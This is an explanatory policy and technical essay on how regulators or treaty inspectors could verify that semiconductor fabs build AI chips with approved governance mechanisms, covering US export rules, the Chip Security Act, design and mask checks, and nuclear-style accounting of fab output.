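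BIS settled the question with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of it concerns Chinese companies that rent AI chips in other countries' data centres. But it also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and gives the foundry scheme its own licence requirement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foundry or packaging house now needs a licence to ship a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

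The new rule also makes the presumption harder to rebut. Designers can no longer rely on a foundry's or packaging house's statement about transistor count if they or their parent company are based in China or another country of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that advanced-chip designers in Israel can't qualify as authorised either, and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

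As of December 2026, the foundry rule is in force in a stricter form than the original. It could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The tightening seems to have affected ordinary chips too. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked compliance. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and self-driving chips. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which relayed the report, adds that TSMC has not confirmed it. BIS introduced the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips in January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* treats it as new. The November change affected how many designers can get out of the presumption.

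### The Chip Security Act

The foundry rule is about who receives advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a governance mechanism in the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsor the House version.

The May 2025 text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips, and products containing them, have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, as long as it was feasible when the bill became law. A signed reply to a timed challenge would presumably qualify.

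Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved from its declared location, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The Commerce Department could verify where exported chips were and keep a record of their locations and users. It would also study with the Defense Department whether to require further mechanisms later.

All these duties fall on the companies that export chips and on the government. The May 2025 text gives no one the right to enter a fab, compare masks with a design or take dies off a production line. It also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. An exporter could comply by updating the software on chips with the same circuits as today's, which would leave a fab inspector with nothing new to look for. Software is probably the only option on that timetable, since Ansari thinks tamper-resistant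 hardware versions still need research.

The later study could matter more to fabs. If the Commerce Department required mechanisms built into the circuits, it would need a way to check whether foundries had made them. For ordinary commercial exports, it might accept a company's own certificate, since Nvidia has little to gain from secretly leaving out a location check that its customers hardly notice. But a certificate would be weak evidence that a chip contains a mechanism customers would pay to avoid.

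The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the US chip industry, objected to the bill but offered to explore with Congress ways to address the risks. Nvidia has argued more broadly against building remote controls into chips, and its chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would create weaknesses hackers could exploit. That objection is much stronger against a remote off-switch than against a location check that can only report. But even a location check handles secret keys, and a badly designed one could expose them or reveal where customers keep their chips.

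The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. The Senate later included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two related measures. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would strengthen congressional oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would force allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

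By 4 December, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put all three measures in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said the measures had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, though its final wording may differ from the text of May 2025.

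### Accredited plants for defence chips

The US government already vets chip plants when it is the customer. A Pentagon agency called the Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits "trusted suppliers" to make chips for weapons and other sensitive systems. The programme grew out of a 2004 government contract with IBM. It accredits companies for separate steps in production, including design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing, so that a chip can stay with vetted companies throughout.

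An accredited supplier has to maintain a chain of custody, a record of who held the chips at every stage, and protect the chips from tampering and reverse engineering. A verifier would want much the same for AI chips. The programme shows that commercial plants will accept outside scrutiny of their security and handling, at least for a customer they want to keep.

It also shows how a plant can change after the government has vetted it. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the Pentagon had to decide whether it could still trust them under a foreign owner. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, the programme's main foundry, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips and fell behind the leading edge. A mandate for AI chips would need to require a fresh review whenever a plant changed owners. The government also couldn't simply choose a plant that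 was easy to vet, because only a few companies can make the chips.

Accreditation also depends on the supplier and the government both wanting a chip that nobody has altered. The plant has no reason to help an adversary and would lose its contracts if it did. Under an agreement between rivals, the plant's own government might order it to cheat, so a good security record would offer much less reassurance. Accreditation suits a domestic regulator better. BIS's approved list of packaging houses already works in a similar way, though BIS uses it to get truthful transistor counts and doesn't certify how the companies handle chips.

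### Choices in drafting a fab mandate

A mandate would have to cover what the rules above leave out. The table compares those rules with the draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

| Instrument | Who must act | What someone checks | Inspectors in the fab |
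|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry Due Diligence Rule (in force) | Foundries and packaging houses | Who designed the chip and how many transistors it has | No |
| Chip Security Act (May 2025 text) | Chip exporters | Where a chip is after export | No |
| Defence accreditation (in use) | Suppliers that want the work | Security and custody at each plant | Yes, with the supplier's consent |
| MIRI draft treaty (proposed) | Member states | How many AI chips plants make and where they go | Yes |

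A mandate needs to define which chips it covers in terms that a fab can apply before it starts making a chip. Export controls mainly define AI chips by performance, but a foundry has to rely on the designer for that information. The foundry knows the process generation and die area itself, but a rule based on process generation alone would also require licence checks in phone chips.

The foundry rule offers a way around this. A mandate could presume that every chip above a certain transistor count needs the mechanism and let a vetted designer show that a particular product doesn't. It would have to count the transistors on all the dies in a package, or customers would split one large chip into several small ones. The limit would also need regular revision. BIS has already scheduled increases in its limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory, presumably because ordinary chips gain transistors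 with each generation. A higher limit spares more of those chips but also lets through AI chips that are more powerful.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to include chips for domestic use. Covering only exports, as the Chip Security Act does, is easier to defend politically but harder to verify at a fab. A foundry often makes the same die for domestic and foreign buyers, so inspectors would have to trust the seller to export only chips with the mechanism. If every chip had the mechanism, inspectors wouldn't need to know where each one was going.

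If a law binds only the chip designer, the foundry and the packaging company can say that they followed the designer's orders. But making the foundry solely responsible would require it to vouch for circuits it didn't design, and for keys and settings that another company may write in later.

It would make more sense for each company to answer for its own step. The designer would submit the design for approval, the foundry would refuse to start wafers unless the masks matched the approved design, and the packaging house would confirm that it had activated each chip. BIS already collects separate statements from designers, foundries and packaging houses, so this would extend existing practice. But it would also create much more paperwork. BIS expected its eight-month extension alone to bring 75 more requests for a ruling and 20 more approved designers, and those applicants only have to show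 that they are trustworthy. Reviewing the circuits of every new design would take far more specialists.

**Access.** The foundry rule relies on forms and statements, but a fab mandate would have to give inspectors a legal right to enter the plant, see its production records and take away masks or dies for examination. It would also have to override the contracts that keep foundries from analysing customers' design files, or require the designer to send the file directly to the verifier. If inspectors had to give weeks of notice, a plant could finish an unauthorised batch and ship it before they arrived.

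The government could delegate some of the work to private laboratories. A January BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) already requires a qualified third-party laboratory to review every shipment of certain AI chips before it leaves the United States for China. Laboratories could similarly test samples of new chips for a governance mechanism. But they would see only what the company sent them unless the law also let them choose their samples at the plant.

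**Penalties.** The possible $1 billion fine in the Sophgo case is small next to TSMC's yearly revenue of more than $100 billion. Losing approved status might worry a foundry or packaging house more. BIS can suspend or revoke a packaging house's listing, after which the house's statements about transistor counts no longer help its customers. But this threat isn't very credible against TSMC, because revoking its approved status would hold up much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

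The law also has to settle what happens when a customer deceives the foundry. A foundry liable only for what it knew has a reason not to ask too many questions, while one liable for every mistake may refuse small or unfamiliar designers. The November 2026 rule takes a middle course with data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the chip seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A fab mandate could treat a designer's refusal to explain part of a circuit in the same way.

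The United States can regulate chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rules, which extend export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make chips above its thresholds without these inputs, so almost any leading-edge foundry has to account for the rules. The November rule kept this provision for advanced computing chips.

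Such rules let the United States set conditions on a foreign plant's products and punish the company that breaks them, but they don't authorize American officials to inspect a fab in Taiwan. Inspections there would require Taiwan's consent, perhaps through an agreement in which Taiwanese officials carried them out and shared the results.

The approach also depends on foundries needing American tools or customers, since a foundry that needs neither has no commercial reason to follow an American mandate. American controls already deny Chinese fabs much of the equipment they want, and the Match Act would press allies to deny them more. Only an agreement with China could bring its fabs under oversight, and the Chinese government would surely ask for equivalent access to plants that serve the United States.

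MIRI's draft treaty takes that approach. It would require each member state to open the plants on its territory to an international technical body. Monitoring would follow chips from the fab to a declared data centre. This deals with the foreign-plant problem directly, but only for countries that join.

The draft relies mainly on knowing where every chip is, and would require AI chips in any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in monitored facilities. A separate MIRI proposal, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, is closer to a fab mandate in the sense used here because it includes checks on designs and governance mechanisms. Governments could adopt these provisions without sharing MIRI's aim of halting AI development. For example, they could allow unlimited production but still require every fab to register its designs. Inspectors would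 then have no quota to enforce, but they would still have to count chips to make sure that none left the plant unrecorded.

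## Checking the chip design and the masks before production

If a law lets foundries make only approved designs, someone must approve the designs and check that the fab's masks were made from the approved file. A verifier would do most of this work on computers before the fab starts its first wafer. Many of these checks are already routine in the chip industry.

Companies run those checks to find mistakes. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop of academic, industry and government experts, observes that companies put great effort into confirming that a chip does what its designers intended, but much less into finding out whether it does anything else. A verifier has to check both, because a chip can have a working licence check and a hidden way around it.

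| Step | What the verifier needs to see | What the step leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review the source design | The mechanism's source code and all its connections to the rest of the chip | Whether parts the verifier hasn't seen can bypass it |
| Match the layout to the source | The source and the final layout, and usually the files in between | Whether the source itself is sound |
| Record a hash of the layout | The final file, once | Whether the foundry uses that file |
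| Match the masks to the layout | The mask data and an inspection of each mask | Which masks the fab will load |
| Control the masks | Each mask's identity, location and use | What happens to the chips after fabrication |

### Reviewing the source design

Engineers write the source design as text in a hardware description language, specifying what each part of the chip does in each clock cycle. A reviewer would look for debug paths that bypass a licence check, and would also want to know what state the check starts in at power-on and whether anything else on the chip can change its counters.

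The hardest part is deciding what to compare the source design with. CCC and SRC describe specifications that run to hundreds or thousands of pages of ordinary language and leave room for ambiguity. In 2013 companies had no generally usable way to prove that a source design met such a specification, so they relied on testing. Tests generally miss a deliberately hidden function that only a rare combination of events triggers.

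A mandate could avoid some of this by stating its requirements as precise rules, such as "no result leaves this arithmetic unit while the licence counter is at zero". Formal verification tools can sometimes prove that such a rule holds for every possible input, whereas a simulation tries only some of them. According to the 2013 report, software researchers can prove that a program follows such security rules without a full description of what it is meant to do. A verifier could likewise check the licence rule without understanding everything else in the processor, though the proof would cover only the rules that had been written down.

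Designers also buy many parts of a chip ready-made from other companies, including memory controllers, data links and encryption circuits. CCC and SRC found that the buyer of such a block often can't tell how thoroughly its supplier has checked it. Some blocks also contain firmware, which source inspectors are unlikely to make much sense of. If a supplier delivers a block in encrypted form or as a finished layout, the chip designer has no readable source to pass on. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on custom chips for the military. According to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, the guidance treats bought-in encryption blocks as untrusted until they have been independently verified. PQShield sells such blocks and would benefit if buyers preferred audited suppliers, but the principle is sensible.

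The blocks that matter most for a governance mechanism are those that can reach it, such as the ones that control power, clocks, memory and debugging. A mandate would have to require the suppliers of these blocks to give the verifier access to the source, since the chip designer may have no right to share it.

### Open-source roots of trust

Publishing the source would let every party to an agreement review it. Two open-source roots of trust already exist, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit, launched OpenTitan in 2019 as a design for a security chip, but companies can also adapt it for use inside a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra to be built into data-centre processors.

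American and Chinese reviewers could examine the same OpenTitan or Caliptra files and run the same tests on them. That would help ease a state's fear that circuits approved by another country contain a back door. Using one of these designs would also spare each chip designer from writing its own root of trust, which verifiers would have to learn from scratch.

Both designs can support attestation, and therefore location reporting, but neither is a governance mechanism, and neither limits what the rest of the processor can compute. Companies also have to add parts that depend on the foundry's process, such as memory cells, the fuses that hold secret keys, and the source of electrical noise used to generate random numbers. These parts are usually confidential, even though they are among those a reviewer would most like to see. Published code also doesn't prove what a company built, so the verifier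 still has to trace the layout back to a particular published version.

A single root of trust also gives attackers one small target. Petrie (2025) warns in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a physical attack on one critical point could defeat mechanisms based on existing security hardware and firmware. An open-source root of trust is easier to review, but security still depends on that one point.

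### From source to layout

A synthesis tool translates the source design into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. A place-and-route tool then positions each gate and draws the wires, producing the shapes that make up the layout. The tools rearrange the circuit to make it faster or smaller, so nobody could compare the layout with the source by eye.

Companies use equivalence checking to compare successive versions of a chip design. A program pairs each register (a circuit that stores data between clock ticks) in one version with its counterpart in the next, then proves that the logic feeding both gives the same result for every input. A final check, called layout versus schematic, confirms that the layout matches the transistors and connections listed in the last netlist.

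These proofs protect against bad design tools as well as honest mistakes. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* lists design software among the 18 categories of compromise in the NSA's new threat catalogue. If a synthesis tool added or removed a circuit, an independent checker should find the difference, so the verifier has to trust the checker rather than the tool, and preferably gets the checker from another supplier. Equivalence checking doesn't detect a back door in the source, because a faithful layout will contain it too.

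The usual checks also depend on intermediate files and hints from the team that made the chip. *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence* (Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues) proposes a way for a separate team to check the chip without those files or hints. The team works out the netlist from the shapes in the mask data and compares it directly with the source design. This suits a verifier who doesn't trust the designer's records. The researchers, mostly from Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop US nuclear weapons, wanted the method for defence and safety-critical chips.

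In 2015, researchers reported trying three equivalence checkers on four designs. One program verified all four, another verified only one, and the third verified none. Only one of the four netlists was extracted from a real layout file. The researchers made the other three by scrambling existing netlists to imitate extracted ones.

The largest of the four designs had 8,627 registers and used a 350-nanometre process, decades older than today's. The tools have probably improved since, but a data-centre processor with tens of billions of transistors is a far larger problem. A verifier would do better to apply this method to the mechanism and the circuits it connects to, and rely on the company's own step-by-step checks for the rest. The designer could help by keeping the mechanism as a distinct unit throughout synthesis, though this would make the chip somewhat slower or larger.

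### Fixing the approved file

Once the layout passes, the verifier computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. The verifier can keep or even publish the hash without revealing the design.

*New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from the American defence industry association NDIA, warns that in normal commercial production an adversary can copy the design at each stage of fabrication, modify it and slip it back into the fab. If the verifier recomputes the hash when mask-making begins, a swapped file won't match. The verifier must compute the original hash on the same file that its reviewers examined, or a company could show them one design and register another. Files that describe identical shapes can also have different hashes if their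 dates or the order of their contents differ, so the parties would have to agree on an exact file or a standard format.

The masks will never match the approved layout exactly, because the foundry distorts the shapes so that they print correctly, adds filler patterns to keep the wafer flat, and may split one dense layer over several masks. CCC and SRC note that foundries may also change a layout to make it easier to manufacture, usually but not always in consultation with the designer. A verifier therefore needs a way to tell these ordinary changes from forbidden ones.

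The verifier could rerun the foundry's processing on the approved layout and check that it produces the same mask data. This would be a strict test, but it requires the foundry's software and settings, which are trade secrets. Or the verifier could simulate what the masks will print and compare that with the approved layout, allowing small differences. This requires less exact knowledge of the process but leaves more room for argument about what counts as small. According to PQShield, the NSA's guidance already calls for checks on the layout after tape-out, though their purpose is to make sure that later processing doesn't remove protections against spying on the chip's keys.

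### Why the masks matter

A lithography machine projects the same mask onto the wafer repeatedly, so any change in the mask appears in every exposure. Blackwell's compute dies are about as large as one exposure can cover, so each mask carries a single copy of the die. A mask for smaller dies carries several copies, and an inspector would have to check every copy, because one could differ from the others.

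To make both compliant and non-compliant chips, a fab would therefore generally need at least one extra mask, unless someone altered the chips later. Electron-beam machines can write patterns on a wafer without a mask, but they are far too slow to make AI chips in quantity.

Cheating might take only a few extra masks rather than a complete second set. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and changing the wiring on one layer might be enough to disconnect a mechanism while leaving all its transistors in place. Designers regularly fix faults by replacing only a few masks. Nvidia, for example, changed the Blackwell masks without a new tape-out. Someone who checked only that a fab had ordered one full mask set could easily miss the cheating.

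The verifier would need to register every mask, including duplicates. Fabs make duplicates because masks get dirty or damaged and because a popular product may run on several machines at once. Each entry would give the mask's layer, serial number, data hash, and location. Mask shops already use machines that compare a finished mask with its data file, so an inspector could watch this test or repeat it with a trusted instrument. Seals could protect the mask on its way to the fab. The inspector should repeat the test after any repair, because repairs change the mask's pattern.

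A fab's machine logs normally record which mask printed each layer of each batch. If a fab processed 1,000 wafers but used the approved mask for some layer on only 800 of them, something else must have printed that layer on the other 200. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes plans to assure military chips using data that designers and foundries already collect at each step. A domestic regulator could use mask logs in the same way, but a rival state would worry that the fab had forged them.

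Mask-making also adds sites to oversee. According to CCC and SRC, specialist firms typically make the masks, although the largest chipmakers have their own mask shops. The mandate would need to cover the specialists too, or a fab could order an unregistered mask from a company outside it.

Each revised mask would need approval before use. If approval took weeks, a foundry waiting to fix a fault would lose a lot of money. Software can compare the old and new layouts and list every difference, so a verifier could quickly clear a revision that leaves the governance mechanism and its connections untouched. A change to either would go back to the reviewers. Once the new masks were approved, the verifier would have to make sure the fab destroyed the old ones or put them under seal, since they might contain a flaw that the revision fixes.

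### Petrie's ten thousand blocks

A reviewer would have a lot to confirm even for a simple mechanism. For example, Petrie's off-switch, which exists only as a design, would spread thousands of small "security blocks" through an AI chip, each controlling an essential circuit such as a switch that routes data.

When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero and its circuit won't work. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authority that approves the chip's use. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key. The block checks the signature with the matching public key and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops until another licence arrives.

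Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an Nvidia H100

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, which is the point of having so many.

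A single block is small enough to review thoroughly, and it is probably smaller than most of the Sandia test designs. If the designer lays it out once and copies it, software can confirm that all 10,000 copies are identical. If the place-and-route tool fits each one separately into its surroundings, every block needs its own equivalence check. Petrie also suggests mixing several block designs so that one flaw doesn't compromise them all, though this adds to the review.

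The other 79.6 billion transistors are harder to check. Petrie says an auditor must make sure that every route for computation and data in the layout passes through several blocks. Otherwise an owner could run work using only the parts of the chip that no block controls. The auditor should pay particular attention to spare units, which large chips have so that a manufacturer can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip. The same feature might let someone bypass a group of blocks.

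In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the circuit pattern, so the masks fix it and nobody can change it after fabrication. A reviewer can read it directly from the layout, which reveals no secret because the key is public. The reviewer must confirm that all 10,000 blocks carry the right authority's key, since a block with a different key would still work but would accept licences signed by the wrong party. One way to check whose key it is would be to ask the authority to sign a fresh message, then verify the signature with the key found in the layout.

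Fixing the key in the masks means that no key has to be loaded later, which removes one way a mechanism can be installed but not activated. But it also makes keys harder to replace. Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches, to limit the damage if a thief gets one. With keys in the masks, each new key would need at least one new mask and another inspection. If a thief obtained the private key, nobody could change the public key in chips already sold.

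If a block repeats a random number, its owner can reuse the old licence. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At two licences per block a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly 36 trillion numbers in five years. The chance that a new number matches one of those is about 1 in 10²⁵. That estimate holds only if the numbers are truly random, and Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify. A rigged generator could produce numbers that look random but come from a much shorter list.

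He therefore suggests including some blocks that count their licences instead. These would record each licence in one-way fuses, and 2,000 fuses would last five years at one licence a day. But the fuses need a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

Petrie also wants the review to assure the chip's owner that the blocks can't leak data or stop legitimate work. The random numbers have to leave the data centre, so an owner might fear that some of them are really encrypted secrets. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. The owner's reviewers would want to trace every wire into the random number generator to check that none carries user data.

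### How exposed a layout is to the foundry

An approved layout can make it harder or easier for a foundry to tamper with the chip. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that estimates how exposed a layout is. The tool looks for empty space where extra circuits would fit, measures how tightly other wires surround the important ones, and calculates how far the extra circuits would be from their target. It then counts the ways a foundry could add each of several known hardware Trojans, with zero being the ideal score.

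A study of more than 60 layouts of three designs (a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit) found that some existing defences were ineffective. Others reduced the number of openings for an attacker but still left tens to thousands of them.

A verifier could require a good score before approving a layout. Filling the whole chip with cells that reveal tampering isn't feasible because it leaves too little room for wires, so the verifier could tell the designer to fill the empty space around the mechanism first. The foundry is also limited in how it can make room for tampering. Enlarging the die would reveal the change, and rearranging existing circuits could delay production or break the chip's timing.

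The tool covers only additions, but the most obvious way to cheat on a governance mandate is to remove or disconnect something. Trippel and colleagues left out removals partly because other methods address them and partly because they knew of no removal that was both stealthy and controllable. That seems fair for a licence check. A chip without the check will keep running after its licence expires, which a test of the finished chip would reveal. A chip that passes the test but can still evade the check needs a hidden switch, which usually means an added circuit. Even for additions, a low score means only that the known attacks are hard to fit in.

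CCC and SRC judged Trojans more likely to enter during design than during fabrication, because stealing access to design files is easier than getting into a fab. A domestic regulator might therefore spend more on reviewing source code and controlling access to files than on checking the foundry. A state checking a rival's own fabs couldn't assume that fabrication was the less likely route.

### How much checking is enough

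No verifier could examine every circuit in every advanced chip this closely. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose setting the level of assurance by how critical a chip is. They considered threats from design through manufacturing and concluded that no existing countermeasure is enough by itself. They therefore recommend several layers of defence, concentrated on the products and steps where an attack would do the most harm. They also want neutral third parties to do the verifying, with ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets, so that even geopolitical rivals could rely on the results.

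The US military already sorts chips in a similar way, using three levels defined in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022). According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a chip's level depends on how critical the chip is to its system and how much harm the nation would suffer if that system failed or an enemy subverted it. The August 2026 guidance on custom chips covers only the lowest level so far.

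That guidance would be an incomplete model for AI chips. Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, reports that the guidance mainly addresses single-die packages and excludes firmware and most multi-chip packages. Blackwell is a multi-chip package, and several governance mechanisms depend on firmware. A verifier could still adapt the guidance's acceptance criteria for design files and its list of threats at every stage from the first requirements to delivery.

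AI chips probably belong in the highest tier. There are few such designs to review, and each approved design may go into millions of chips. A flaw in the design would affect all of those chips, but the cost of the review would also be spread over them, so a thorough check of the design and masks could be cheap per chip even if it took a team of specialists several months. Finding enough specialists who don't work for the companies under review may be harder than paying them.

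Separate checks at each company are worth less if the companies cooperate to cheat. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines how threats worsen when adversaries at different stages work together. A designer who helps the foundry can leave convenient empty space in the layout and explain which wires matter. Under a treaty, one government might control the designer, the mask shop and the fab, and all their records would match. The verifier would then need its own staff in the mask shop and would still have to compare finished dies with the approved layout.

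## Counting what a declared fab produces

A fab can use the same approved masks to print ten thousand wafers or fifty thousand, and every die will match the approved design. The verifier therefore also has to find out how many AI chips the fab makes. Unrecorded dies could end up in a hidden data centre, and their governance mechanisms might never be activated.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines how inspectors could count a declared fab's output under a treaty that required states to report all their leading-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. A fab could break this treaty by understating how many chips its reported machines produce. To detect this, inspectors would put sensors on the machines, check the fab's purchases and monitor its gates. The fab could also hide extra machines on the site. To find those, inspectors would search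 the plant, compare the building with its plans, and watch for machines or parts coming in.

Baker doesn't recommend the scheme as policy, and nobody appears to have tried it in a fab. The scheme shows how methods that states have accepted for nuclear weapons and fuel might apply to chips.

### Two nuclear precedents

The precedent for watching a factory's gates is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. According to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated plants that had made such missiles. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the trucks or the plant.

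Russia later developed a missile that broke the treaty, but the gate inspections had ended by then, so the violation is weak evidence about whether the inspections worked.

Nuclear material accountancy is the precedent for keeping a plant's books. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each plant's account with a simple balance:

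material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A fab's version would be:

wafers unaccounted for = wafers in process at the start + wafer starts − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − wafers in process at the end

Wafers are easier to account for than nuclear material. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, which inspectors can measure only to within some error, so a small imbalance is normal. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, so the account should balance with no discrepancy. The main difficulty starts when the wafers are cut into dies and someone decides which dies work.

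Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. This is encouraging, though with so few attempts it is hard to know how well the safeguards would detect a determined one. The safeguards' known failures were at undeclared sites, which need different detection methods.

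### Declarations and production records

The fab would first declare its machines, with a serial number and location for each, and then report its wafer starts, finished wafers and scrap for each product. The declaration would give inspectors a specific claim to test and make any unlisted machine or wafer a violation, though it wouldn't reveal violations by itself.

A fab that knew when inspectors were coming could correct its figures just beforehand. The IAEA deals with this through "mailbox" declarations, which an operator files regularly, before knowing whether an inspection will follow, and can't change later. Baker suggests something similar for data centres and chip stores, which would have to hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them. A fab could likewise report each day's movements and keep finished wafers for, say, two days. Inspectors who arrived without warning could then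 compare the report with the wafers still on site.

They would have a lot of wafers to compare. At nuclear plants, a yearly stocktake can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and operators usually shut the plant down for it. A leading-edge fab runs around the clock, and a wafer takes about three months to get through it. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month would therefore have about 30,000 in process at any time:

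10,000 wafers a month × 3 months = 30,000 wafers

If 100 of those wafers had gone missing, the fab could claim for weeks that they were still somewhere on the line.

Production software makes this excuse easier to check. Wafers travel through a fab in carriers that hold up to 25, and the software logs every step each carrier goes through. Inspectors could pick carriers from the log and ask to see them, then pick others off the production line and look them up in the log. A logged carrier that can't be found suggests missing wafers, while a carrier on the line with no log entry suggests undeclared production.

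A fab working with its government could keep a false log, but the log would have to match the machines' own logs, the maintenance records and the wafer test results. Keeping them all consistent would take a lot of forgery every day for years. If the verifier recorded a hash of the log each night, the fab couldn't rewrite old entries, but it could still make false new ones. Staff interviews might help expose these, because somebody has to load and unload the extra wafers.

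A domestic regulator can also compare the fab's wafer count with the chip designer's invoices. The two should match, because foundries usually charge customers by the wafer. Under a treaty, this check works only if the designer and the fab aren't cheating together.

### Sensors on lithography machines

Baker proposes putting instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on the systems that power them, to measure production directly. Lithography machines are the obvious place, because every wafer goes back to one for each patterned layer.

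Large AI dies are especially easy to count this way. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimetres and, like Blackwell's, nearly fills an exposure, so each exposure prints one layer of one die. A sensor that counted the exposures for a single layer would count the dies almost directly, apart from the incomplete ones at the wafer's edge.

The sensor would also have to identify the mask, since the same machine may print phone processors an hour later. Some exposures don't add a die, because fabs routinely strip off a badly aligned layer and print it again. A fab could therefore pass off extra production as reprinting. Inspectors could check this by comparing exposure counts for several layers, since an extra wafer adds exposures to all of them, while genuine reprinting varies from layer to layer.

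Tampering is a bigger worry, because the fab's engineers open these machines for maintenance and could disconnect a sensor or feed it a false signal. A sealed camera over the loading port would be harder to interfere with, but it would count wafers without showing which mask printed them. Power readings would show only that a machine is running. Baker doesn't give a design for the sensors, and there appears to be no published example of a sensor that a rival state could trust on a lithography machine.

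Without such sensors, inspectors can still work out an upper limit. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it could make. Suppose an EUV machine prints 100 wafers an hour on average, including downtime, and the design needs 15 EUV layers. Over a 720-hour month, one machine could handle:

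100 × 720 ÷ 15 = 4,800 wafers

Three machines could handle 14,400 wafers a month. If the fab declared 10,000, it would have room for up to 4,400 more, enough for over 250,000 H100-sized dies. The speeds and layer counts used here are illustrative. Some slack is normal because machines break down and orders vary. Comparing declared output with this limit would expose a fab that claimed to make far less than its equipment allows, but not one that made one percent more than it reported.

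### Cameras and gates

Cameras would mainly be used to detect wafers leaving the normal route. In a leading-edge fab, automated vehicles move most wafer carriers along overhead tracks, so a person carrying one away would stand out. Cameras could also cover storage rooms, loading docks and machines that the fab has declared idle.

The IAEA already relies on this sort of equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites more than 1,400 IAEA surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Encryption protects the footage in transit to inspectors, but it doesn't prevent someone from holding a picture in front of the lens. Footage also can't show whether a closed carrier holds 20 wafers or 25. Weighing the carrier could, since a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams.

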